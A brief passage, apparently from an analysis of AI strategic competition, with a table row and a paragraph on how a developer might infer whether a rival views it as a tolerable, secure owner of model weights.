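| Intolerable and insecure | It can steal or sabotage the AI, so it may feel less need to hurry | The rival has no honest proof to offer, and announcing future defences may give the competitor a deadline |

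A developer may not know whether a competitor considers it a tolerable owner of the weights. The competitor's questions could hint at the answer. A competitor that keeps asking who can reach the weights may well fear that someone else will take them, while one that mainly asks what the chips are training probably fears the developer itself. But a competitor planning to steal the weights would also want to know who can reach them.
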